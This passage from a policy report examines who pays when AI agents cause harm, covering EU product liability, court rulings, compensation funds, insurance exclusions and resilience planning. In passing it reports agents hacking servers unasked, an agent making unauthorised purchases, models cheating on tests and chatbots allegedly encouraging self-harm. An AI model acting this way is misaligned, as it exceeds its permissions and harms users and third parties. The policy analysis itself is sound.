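For now, the federal government relies on pressure. On 9 October, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published on 2 December, still found essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

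### What changes in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Under the revised directive, a manufacturer is liable for defects whether or not it was careless, including defects introduced by updates under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

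The directive also eases the burden of proof. Claimants who show that their case is plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

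Even so, the directive would do little for the victims of Alice's agent. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Z. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, such as family photographs wiped by an agent. It does not cover purely financial loss, so customers who lost money to identity thieves would have to rely on another law.

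Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Claimants may therefore still struggle to get compensation for harm caused by unforeseeable behaviour, even under strict liability, although member states can remove the defence.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive that might have helped Z, the AI Liability Directive. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had proved certain kinds of fault, a court could have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did. For systems that weren't high-risk, which probably include a booking assistant, this presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in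 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims like Z's depend on each country's fault rules.

### What courts have decided

No court appears to have decided who must pay for damage an AI agent caused without being asked. The closest rulings concern simpler software or text an AI system wrote.

In Quoine v B2C2, Singapore's highest court considered trades between two automated systems. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials and so lost access to outside prices. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that B2C2 had known they were a mistake. The majority held that when a program follows fixed rules, the relevant knowledge is what its programmer knew when he wrote it. B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. One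 judge disagreed and would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price genuine.

IMDA doubts that the majority's approach applies to agents built on language models, because these agents can make choices their programmers never considered. If courts looked only at the programmer's state of mind, companies might escape responsibility because their agents had behaved unexpectedly.

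*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. That reasoning could make it harder for companies to deny responsibility for what their agents do. It may apply less well to Company Y, however, because Google chose to publish the summaries and Company Y never chose to hack anyone.

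More rulings may follow. Axios reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### Hard proof and shared blame

Some members of the Singapore group thought it nearly impossible for a victim to show what went wrong inside an agent. The code may be secret, and the fault may lie in the training data instead. Even an expert may not know how much data would have been enough. Other members replied that courts have always dealt with difficult evidence and would adapt.

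Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's data. This supports the optimists, because the same reasoning applies to an agent that hacks a server. But the inference shows only that something went wrong, and the victim still has to choose whether to hold the developer, Company Y or the supplier of a tool liable.

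Older doctrines offer some help in deciding who should be liable. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers whether existing tort rules, including market share liability, can handle harm from AI. Under market share liability, courts divide a loss between manufacturers according to their sales when nobody can tell whose product did the damage. With agents, however, investigators can often identify the model but can't easily establish how much of the blame belongs to it and how much to the software and instructions around it.

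A simpler solution is to let victims claim the full amount from any one of a defined group of companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. The Singapore group discussed this and a variant in which the law names one company to pay first, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the victim. Z would then not have to argue about who was to blame, provided the company could afford to pay.

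Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin proposed a similar rule in the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a deployer could in some circumstances stand in for the developer and be liable to the same extent. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which would prevent a developer from shifting all the risk to its customers. But the text published by the U.S. Congress counts anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes as a deployer. Unless courts read the stand-in rule narrowly, Alice could be liable for a model she had no way to test.

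### Slow cases

The Quoine trades took place in April 2017, and the final judgment came in February 2020. Both companies had complete records and knew whom to sue. A case about the inner workings of a language model, with four defendants blaming one another, could easily take longer.

A slow case can still deter harm, because a company that expects to pay damages in three years has a reason to be careful today. Delay does more to weaken the argument that liability compensates victims. A small business that an agent has knocked offline may close before the judgment, or accept a poor settlement to avoid the wait. The Singapore group suggested simpler and faster tribunals for consumers' disputes over AI. These tribunals would suit a claim for a few hundred pounds better than a dispute over a data breach.

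Negligence law develops slowly because judges work out what reasonable care requires one case at a time. By the time they have decided what a company should have done about an agent released in 2026, the company will have replaced the model several times. Strict liability depends less on such rulings, because a company that pays for all the damage its agent causes has to work out the right precautions itself.

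### Useful products and open models

Broad strict liability could keep useful agents off the market. The Singapore group noted that earlier strict rules mostly covered activities of limited scope, while an agent's mistakes can spread widely and unpredictably. Companies may refuse to accept a risk nobody can quantify. Republican senators at the September hearing worried that new rules would help China overtake the United States. However, The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) explains that strict liability moves the risk from society to companies seeking vast revenues. Without it, people like Z's customers carry the risk.

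Suppose an assistant brings each user £5 of benefit a month and does £1 of damage to strangers. A company that pays for the damage can charge £3 and still have £2 left for its other costs. If the benefit were £1 and the damage £5, the company would have to withdraw the assistant, which would be the right result. Liability works this way as long as the company can charge for the benefit and estimate the damage. The group's suggestions deal mainly with the difficulty of estimating damage. Legislators could cap liability, restrict strict liability to high-risk uses, or exclude losses several steps removed from the agent.

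Under strict liability, a careful company pays less over many claims than a careless one. Some members also objected that strict liability treats the two identically, but that is true only of a single claim. Their warning that users might become reckless if someone else always paid was more convincing.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, often fail the first condition. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from most users and can't switch off their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. If it had to pay for all the damage, it might stop publishing models even when they do far more good than harm. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in it. This protects volunteers and researchers and usually leaves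 the victim with a company to sue, but not when someone downloads a free model and runs the agent at home.

Liability can also make companies secretive, because a frank incident report may become evidence against the company that wrote it. ARI describes an alternative, the "carrot", in which companies receive immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and openness about their practices, but victims lose their claims. The EU's approach preserves those claims and discourages secrecy. If a company withholds evidence after a court has ordered disclosure, the court presumes that its product was defective. This works only if the evidence exists, so the law must also require companies to keep records of what their agents do.

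## The case for insurance and no-fault compensation

Z, the cloud company that Alice's agent broke into, would have to show which of four parties was to blame before any of them paid. A no-fault scheme, which ARI calls the "net", would pay Z first and settle the question of blame later or not at all. The victim has to show only that an agent caused the harm and that the scheme covers that kind of harm.

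The main attraction of insurance and no-fault compensation is speed, since a victim may not be able to wait years for a judgment. Fault rules can also deny compensation to victims who made small mistakes. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. As ARI points out, in four US states and the District of Columbia a person who is even 1% at fault for a loss recovers nothing, so the login might have defeated a negligence claim. Under a no-fault scheme, it would not affect his claim. Companies benefit too, because they can budget for a regular contribution more easily than for a lawsuit.

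### How a fund would work

ARI wants a schedule of payments for each category of harm, such as unauthorised transactions or business disruption. It doesn't propose rates or caps, so the figures in this example are invented. Companies that sell agents pay 50p a month for each of their 2 million users, raising £12 million a year. A tenth goes on administration, and the remaining £10.8 million covers 18,000 claims averaging £600. No claimant can receive more than £50,000. Z, which has lost £80,000, proves the break-in from its server logs and receives £50,000 two months later. It can still sue for the other £30,000. The fund takes over Z's right to recover the £50,000 already paid (subrogation) and pursues Company Y for it.

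The fund then has to prove what Z would have had to prove. It is better able to do so because it sees thousands of claims, can afford experts and can wait for the money. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund similarly pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the cost from the polluter. No-fault car insurance, which twelve US states use, instead preserves liability by letting people sue if their injuries exceed a set threshold.

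ARI suggests starting with a pilot in a narrow field, such as agents that handle money, where the fund would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum sum. A minimum of $50 would keep down the cost of processing claims, but it would have excluded Fowler's claim for the eggs.

### Two existing schemes

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who don't have to show that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act caps compensation for property damage at £1.2 million per accident but sets no cap for injuries. A policy can exclude the policyholder's own losses if they made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, but the insurer must still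 compensate other people who were harmed.

Very few cars on British roads have qualified as self-driving, so the Act has had little testing in practice. It also relies on compulsory car insurance and on number plates that victims can use to find the insurer, and AI agents have neither.

The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The government publishes a table of injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. People whose injury fits the table don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can try to show that something else did. Awards for pain and suffering and awards for a death are each capped at $250,000. Claimants must normally go through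 the programme before they can sue a manufacturer.

The programme has often been slow. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims had taken several years. The parties don't have to settle who was to blame, but they can still dispute the cause, which is difficult to resolve when an injury isn't in the table. An agent fund would have the same trouble with some harms. Payment records can show within minutes that an agent bought the wrong ticket, but it would be hard to establish whether months of conversation with an agent made someone's depression worse.

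### Immunity in return for safeguards

ARI examines two bills from 2025 that would enact the rival approach it calls the "carrot", immunity in return for scrutiny. California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit AI developers. A developer that passed would gain a defence against claims in California for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their systems. Developers would have to publish how those systems work and fail, and the professionals would be responsible for any errors. A reckless or fraudulent developer would lose the protection.

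Immunity may make developers more open, but whether it is worth granting depends on how good the scrutiny is. Auditors under SB 813 would compete for developers' business, which would reward leniency, and ARI doubts that the attorney general would have the expertise to notice outdated methods. OpenAI had itself cleared Operator for limited release before the agent bought the eggs. If an auditor made a similar misjudgement, the victim would have no claim and would bear the loss.

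Full immunity therefore leaves victims worse off than either liability or a fund would. ARI's narrower versions would hurt victims less. One caps the developer's liability instead of abolishing it. Another blocks claims only from customers, who chose to use the agent, and leaves third parties like Z free to sue. Legislators could also restrict immunity to developers that pay into a compensation fund, so that victims would get money in place of their lost claims.

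### What insurers will cover

Private insurance could provide much of the compensation that a fund would, without a new law, if insurers were willing to sell it. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI, written by Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts forms that much of the industry uses. The forms apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for all of these claims when the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for the other wrongs, and CG 35 08 deals with claims over a company's products and completed work.

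Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which covers any model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition, but a trading program that follows fixed rules probably doesn't.

The forms are optional. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says other policies may still pay for some AI losses. Cyber insurance may cover a privacy breach, and property insurance may cover the interruption when a logistics system fails. General liability policies never covered much of the harm agents cause by making mistakes. They generally don't pay for purely financial loss, and the standard wording doesn't treat electronic data as property, so even before 2026 they wouldn't have covered the Leeds company's tickets or most of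 Z's losses. The exclusions matter more when an agent injures someone, damages equipment or defames a stranger.

It isn't yet clear how many insurers use AI exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that filings for them were increasing, and quoted an expert who expected "rapid adoption" in most lines of insurance. Businesses will find out whether their own policies include one when they renew.

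Some insurers, by contrast, are starting to cover AI expressly. Lerner (2026) reported the first notices of such policies in *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*. Armilla began offering an early product through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. It assesses a customer's AI system at the start, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than it did in that assessment and causes a loss. This condition makes the risk easier to price, but the policy may not cover losses from errors an agent has always made, such as getting one booking in a hundred wrong.

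### Few past losses, and many at once

Insurers price a risk from past claims, and agents have produced few. An insurer that has covered 300 companies for a year without a single claim can be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below about 1%. The true rate could be close to 1% or a hundredth of that. If a typical claim costs £100,000, the right premium before expenses could be £1,000 or £10. Waiting for more data helps less than it would with house fires because customers keep switching to new models. Agents also cause many different kinds of loss, and claims for mistaken purchases are little help in pricing break-ins. ARI suggests that the federal government collect incident reports to build up the evidence.

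*ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel, describes another difficulty, correlated failure, in which one cause produces many claims at once. The risk is serious for agents because so many of them run on models from the same three developers.

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a £100,000 claim, expects to pay £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never pay more than £13 million in a year. If all 10,000 customers instead use one model, which fails for everybody once in a hundred years, the average cost is still £10 million a year, but the insurer owes £1 billion in the year the model fails. If investors want a 5% return for keeping £1 billion available, the insurer's yearly costs rise by £50 million and each customer's premium rises from £1,000 to £6,000.

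An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays for any one event, but its customers may then not be fully compensated in the year when they most need the money. Governments can take on the largest losses, as the British Treasury does for terrorism insurance by backing a reinsurer called Pool Re. A compensation fund would need similar backing. For example, a fund with £12 million a year would be empty after one fault that cost 20,000 people £600 each.

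### When the company has no money

Even the strictest liability rule does little for victims if the company responsible can't pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can happen to people with claims against a young AI firm, although the company makes chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities, not agents. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023. Families later sued, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the company's founders, agreed in principle to settle several cases without disclosing the terms (Fortune, 2026). Signed settlements with children in Colorado were still waiting for judges' approval on 31 July, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

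Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, listing assets of between $50 million and $100 million (Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). Its injured users will probably be among the last creditors to be paid. In a US bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first from their collateral, followed by the lawyers and the costs of running the business during the case, then certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors, who normally include anyone suing over an injury, share whatever is left in proportion to what the company owes them. The filing also halts most lawsuits against the company, so those who haven't settled have to wait.

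Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would get the chatbots without the lawsuits, and the claimants would have to seek payment from the proceeds, which are modest. The winning bid for the platform is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney has bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Before the filing, Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. If that continued until 31 December, when the company expects to complete the sales, the losses would use up about half of the combined $44.7 million from the cash and Disney's bid. A judge is due to consider the sales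 on 7 and 8 December.

It is unknown how much the injured users will receive. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the court would treat the lawsuits, and at that point no official committee represented the unsecured creditors. Families who settled may recover more than their priority among creditors suggests, because Google is a party to the settlements and can afford to pay. A person with a claim against Character.AI alone has no second payer unless the company's insurance covers the claim.

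A start-up selling agents may have far fewer assets than Character.AI, and its agents could still do millions of pounds of damage. Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this, because a company with little to lose has little reason to buy a policy. Compulsory insurance would cover the damage up to the policy's limit, but some operators would still ignore the law or be impossible to find. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund through a levy, compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar body for agents would help victims who couldn't get compensation from an ordinary insurer or through the courts.

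### Flat premiums, careless companies and false claims

A flat contribution charges careful companies as much as careless ones, and if membership is voluntary, the careful ones leave. In a fund with three developers whose agents do £1 million, £2 million and £9 million of damage a year, each would pay in £4 million. The safest developer would leave, and the other two would then have to pay £5.5 million each. The second would leave as well, and only the worst would remain, a process insurers call adverse selection. Compulsory membership would stop companies from leaving, but the safest developer would still pay £3 million a year for damage done by other companies' agents. It would be better to base contributions on each company's claims and, until there are enough claims, on independent tests. The differences in cheating rates that Gray Swan found are wide enough to support a few rough price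 bands, although they don't measure how much damage the cheating does.

ARI also worries about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. The monitoring tool in the earlier example cost £40,000 a year and prevented ten break-ins that would each have done £10,000 of damage. Under a flat levy, buying it saves the company nothing. But if the company has to pay the first £5,000 of every claim, the tool saves it £50,000 a year, which is more than the tool costs. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic safeguards, and a fund can recover its money from those at fault. These measures bring back some of the disputes that a no-fault scheme is meant to avoid, but that seems acceptable because the victim has already been paid while the company and the insurer argue.

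Fraud is harder to deal with. A user could tell an agent to buy a laptop, then keep the laptop and report the purchase as unauthorised. The claimant often controls the best evidence, and insuranceintel warns that claims are difficult to investigate when nobody has preserved the agent's logs, instructions and model version. A fund could require a record from someone else, such as a bank or a booking platform. That would catch some false claims but also turn away honest third parties who never used the agent and don't know who holds the records.

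The fund would also have to decide how closely to check each claim. Investigating every £100 claim at £150 each would cost more than paying them all, so it makes sense to pay most small claims on light evidence, investigate a random sample and prosecute people caught making false claims. A claim for £50,000 justifies a full investigation, so the victims with the largest losses would wait longest.

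## The case for resilience and recoverability alongside prevention

One fault that cost 20,000 people £600 each would empty a compensation fund with £12 million a year. If the companies involved could reverse four fifths of those losses within a few days, the fund could pay the remaining £2.4 million in claims. Supporters of resilience want to spend more on the ability to limit damage, repair it and keep working in the meantime. They would keep prevention, but they think too few people plan for its failure.

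### From Wildavsky to AI

The argument goes back to *Searching for Safety* (1988), in which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it, usually through central regulation. Resilience means letting people try things, learning from the harm that results and recovering from it. *Risk and Safety*, by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, explains that anticipation works only if someone knows what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to stop it without making matters worse. Resilience requires less foresight, because money, knowledge and good communications are useful even in emergencies nobody predicted.

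Wildavsky also held that the same things cause both safety and harm, so banning something risky removes its safety benefits too. A hospital that refuses to use AI agents avoids their mistakes, but it also misses security flaws they might have found in its computers. More controversially, he claimed that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, because otherwise it can't adapt to new dangers. He called this the rule of sacrifice.

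Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience when people could predict a danger well and also knew what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of the book. Overspending by a purchasing agent meets both conditions, because people can foresee it and set a spending limit. They can't foresee every way an agent might improvise around an obstacle, or know what to do about each one. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had earlier argued for another exception. If a small error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, it said, society must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

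Wildavsky's evidence was weaker than his logic. He observed that society had become safer while new hazards kept appearing, and inferred that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replied that many of those hazards had already existed and scientists had discovered them through careful monitoring. He added that some of the gains in health came from governments that monitored the public's health more actively than Wildavsky would have liked. His reply matters for AI agents because people have to notice a harm before they can recover from it.

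In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the argument to AI. They started from four ways to govern a new technology, listed by the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm and suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability comes after harm and suits AI better, but causation is often uncertain and the fear of lawsuits can hold back useful products. Resilience combines action before and after harm, since an organisation prepares in advance to limit damage later.

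Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds expertise in government and makes developers more transparent. The third includes early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth spreads AI widely, for example through open models, so that defenders also have it. They expect the first three groups to help however AI develops, but concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. For harm from today's agents, early warnings and incident reports seem the most useful, because they shorten the time between a fault and its repair.

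The essay predicted that an AI system with dangerous habits would fail in low-stakes work, and that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The break-ins of 2026 weaken the case for relying on gradual adoption in this way, but they strengthen the case for resilience, because the organisations affected had to deal with intrusions that no one had ordered.

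In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures at scale. If agents make one serious mistake in 100,000 actions and take 50 million actions a day, they make 500 serious mistakes a day. He concludes that governments should invest in resilient institutions now instead of waiting for researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend. His mathematical results concern guarantees that would hold in every possible situation, and he accepts that they don't rule out effective prevention in a narrow job.

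*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies that deploy agents strengthen or weaken a society's resilience. It adapts a three-part framework designed for countries. Vulnerability is how exposed a society is, and a company increases it by selling agents to hospitals that come to depend on them. Coping capacity is the ability to respond in the immediate aftermath, which the company can improve with monitoring tools and emergency support. Adaptive capacity is the ability to reduce future harm, for instance by learning from failures that the company has reported openly. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what the company promises than of how its support staff would perform in an emergency.

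### A simple cost model

How much to spend on prevention and how much on recovery depends largely on which losses people can reverse. Suppose a company spends x a year on prevention and y on recovery. Prevention lowers p(x), the chance of a reversible loss, and recovery lowers L(y), the size of that loss. There is also an irreversible loss, K, which happens with chance q(x). Recovery does nothing about K. The company wants to minimise its total expected cost:

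x + y + p(x)L(y) + q(x)K

If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the cheapest plan is for the company to spend on prevention until the last dollar reduces its expected losses, reversible and irreversible together, by one dollar. It should also spend on recovery until the last dollar reduces its expected reversible losses by one dollar. In symbols, −p′(x)L(y) − q′(x)K = 1 and −p(x)L′(y) = 1.

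Prevention and recovery are partial substitutes. A company saves less by preventing a fault it can cheaply reverse, and it has less use for a recovery team if it has few faults. But K appears only in the condition for prevention, so improving recovery doesn't weaken the case for preventing irreversible losses.

In an example with invented numbers, a company's agents take a million actions a year, of which 0.1% go wrong and cost $500 each. Prevention costs $200,000 and halves every risk. Recovery costs $100,000 and reverses 80% of the reversible losses. The second column of figures adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an irreversible $1 billion loss.

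| What the company pays for | Total cost, reversible losses only | Total cost with the irreversible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Prevention | $450,000 | $950,000 |
| Recovery | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Both | $350,000 | $850,000 |

If the company faces only reversible losses, it should buy recovery and skip prevention, which would cost $200,000 but save only another $50,000 in losses. If the company might also lose $1 billion, prevention saves a further $500,000 on average, and buying both becomes the cheapest plan.

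Recovery is worth its price in either case, but adding prevention is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 3 in 10,000. No real company could estimate such a chance with any confidence, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI disasters. Car insurers can count past accidents and poker players can calculate the odds, but forecasters of AI disasters have only their own judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

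Their objection is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, which a company can count in its own records. A company can therefore reasonably use the model to set a budget for recovery, but the model is a poor way to decide how much to spend against a catastrophe.

The 80% figure also needs evidence. If recovery reversed less than 20% of the losses, it would cost the company more than it saved. With prevention already in place, it would have to reverse 40% to be worth buying. A backup that nobody has tried to restore could easily reverse less than that.

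The model also leaves out learning, which was central to Wildavsky's case. A company that investigates its small failures may prevent larger ones later. But Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may develop new faults when it adjusts its behaviour after a mistake.

### Keeping a bank open

Engineers can often restore a damaged database from a saved copy. During the restoration, the institution that owns the database still has to serve people, which takes staff, equipment and agreements with other institutions.

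Payments are a good example because so much else depends on them. In a survey of 25 central banks, reported in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026), more than 70% said that a day-long outage at their country's largest payment provider would seriously threaten financial stability. Yet 92% said that offline payments were unavailable in their country or existed only in limited or proprietary forms. Giesecke+Devrient, which co-published the survey, sells banknotes and payment technology, so it has an interest in the result. But the gap is real, and it is hard to close because someone can spend the same money twice while the system is offline, and it is unclear who should bear the loss. Cash is still the usual fallback. When criminals attacked the payment processor BridgePay in February 2026, some American shops and local governments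 could accept only cash.

One bank could also stand in for another. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her model was Power Banking, which Ukraine set up in 2022 when Russian missile attacks were causing blackouts.

The National Bank of Ukraine's *NBU-Initiated Joint Banking Network POWER BANKING Has Been Created* describes a network of bank branches equipped to operate during blackouts. All 14 of the country's systemically important banks joined, along with some others. They equipped more than 1,000 branches with alternative power, backup communications, extra staff and better access to cash. In a blackout, these branches offer all customers urgent services, including withdrawals and transfers, and people can take out more cash than usual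 from any member bank's machines. By October 2025 the network had 2,396 branches. The central bank's governor said that all 33 in Chernihiv were working after a recent blackout there, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv* (2025).

This is good evidence that competing banks can share branches and cash machines in an emergency. A faulty or hostile agent could instead corrupt a bank's records. A neighbouring bank with electricity and plenty of cash still couldn't safely serve that bank's customers, because it wouldn't know how much money each of them had. To take over, it would need a recent, protected copy of its competitor's accounts, and rules on who may open that copy and who pays for mistakes.

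Breeden also asked whether the most important firms should have completely separate backup systems. Separation matters because the main system and its backup could otherwise fail together. If each fails on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be down on about one day in a million. If shared software causes the failures, both will be down on one day in 1,000, as often as if there were no backup. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Microsoft systems around the world, and a backup that had installed the same update would have failed too. A bank whose agents all run on one model should therefore be able to do its essential work with a different model, or with none.

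Her third suggestion was that firms should be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. Engineers would install trusted copies of the software on clean machines, load data from before the incident, and then check and re-enter the later transactions. This is much slower than switching an infected machine back on, but safer, because an intruder may have stolen passwords or left hidden programs on the old machine. It works only if the firm keeps clean copies where its agents can't reach them. Breeden raised all three ideas as questions, not as policy.

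Rehearsals are cheaper than duplicate systems. An afternoon's exercise would have shown the Leeds travel company that its clerk had no way to suspend the agent. Regulators can run similar exercises for a whole industry, and Breeden wants them to assume that simultaneous failures at many firms are more likely than they have assumed in the past.

### Does a safety net make people careless?

A promise of recovery may create moral hazard, just as insurance can. Wildavsky saw the same danger in governments that rescue large firms.

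In the early 1980s, for example, high interest rates left many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent the money for mortgages, with debts greater than their assets. Federal insurance covered each depositor up to $100,000, so most customers had no reason to withdraw their money. The owners had little of their own money left to lose, and they could make risky property loans knowing that they would keep the profit if the loans succeeded and the insurer would pay if they failed. More than 1,000 of these institutions failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion.

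Deposit insurance was only one cause. Congress had also loosened lending rules, and supervisors let insolvent institutions stay open for years. Deposit insurance is also very valuable because it stops frightened customers from emptying a sound bank. So the episode is strong evidence against protecting firms that have nothing at stake and little supervision, but weaker evidence against safety nets in general.

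The cost example shows where the same problem could arise with agents. A company that pays for all its reversible losses can reasonably buy recovery instead of prevention, because recovery is the cheaper way to deal with its own mistakes. But a company worth $5 million would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a $1 billion disaster, so its share of that risk averages at most $5,000 a year. It will buy recovery alone, even though adding prevention would reduce the total cost to everyone from $1.2 million to $850,000.

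Supporters of resilience can answer that firms should pay for recovery. A shared recovery service could set the same conditions as an insurer, with each firm paying the first part of every loss. That would have little effect on an operator that nobody can find or that has no money left. It is also uncertain how much easy recovery makes people less careful. A manager who knows that engineers can restore any file may well stop reading approval requests, but there seems to be no good measurement of how often this happens with agents.

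### Who pays for resilience

Recovery can also shift burdens to people who had no part in causing the harm. Short made this objection to Wildavsky, who counted a society's total benefits and harms but paid little attention to who received them. People injured by someone else's experiment are unlikely to be comforted by what society learned from it. Simons and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it.

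*Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a minister's advice from December 2026, which came with a warning that AI-related disruption could cut millions of people off from their cash. A second account is a sensible precaution for people with savings to divide, but it is little use to someone with £40 left until payday. The advice also leaves each household to protect itself against a failure at its bank.

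Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they compare AI with the early internet, when computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded by fixing flaws faster, testing their products automatically and paying people who reported weaknesses, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm. They now want similar government help for schools, hospitals and power grids.

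If AI companies don't pay for that help, taxpayers and the hospitals themselves will. The paper's reason for sparing the companies is that criminals, not toolmakers, are responsible when someone misuses a tool. That is a fair point about misuse, but it is much less persuasive when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers without being asked, because then there is no criminal to blame and the developer's own product did the damage.

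Supporters of resilience don't have to defend this division of costs. A government could fund shared backups and emergency teams through a levy on companies that sell agents, and victims could keep their right to sue. Großmann wants those who deploy agents to remain identifiable and accountable, and asks governments to consider who suffers the harms as well as who enjoys the benefits. There is also an economic argument for making companies pay. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as Simons and colleagues summarise it, finds that each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because its benefits are spread so widely. For example, a bank that pays for an emergency network also helps its competitors' customers.

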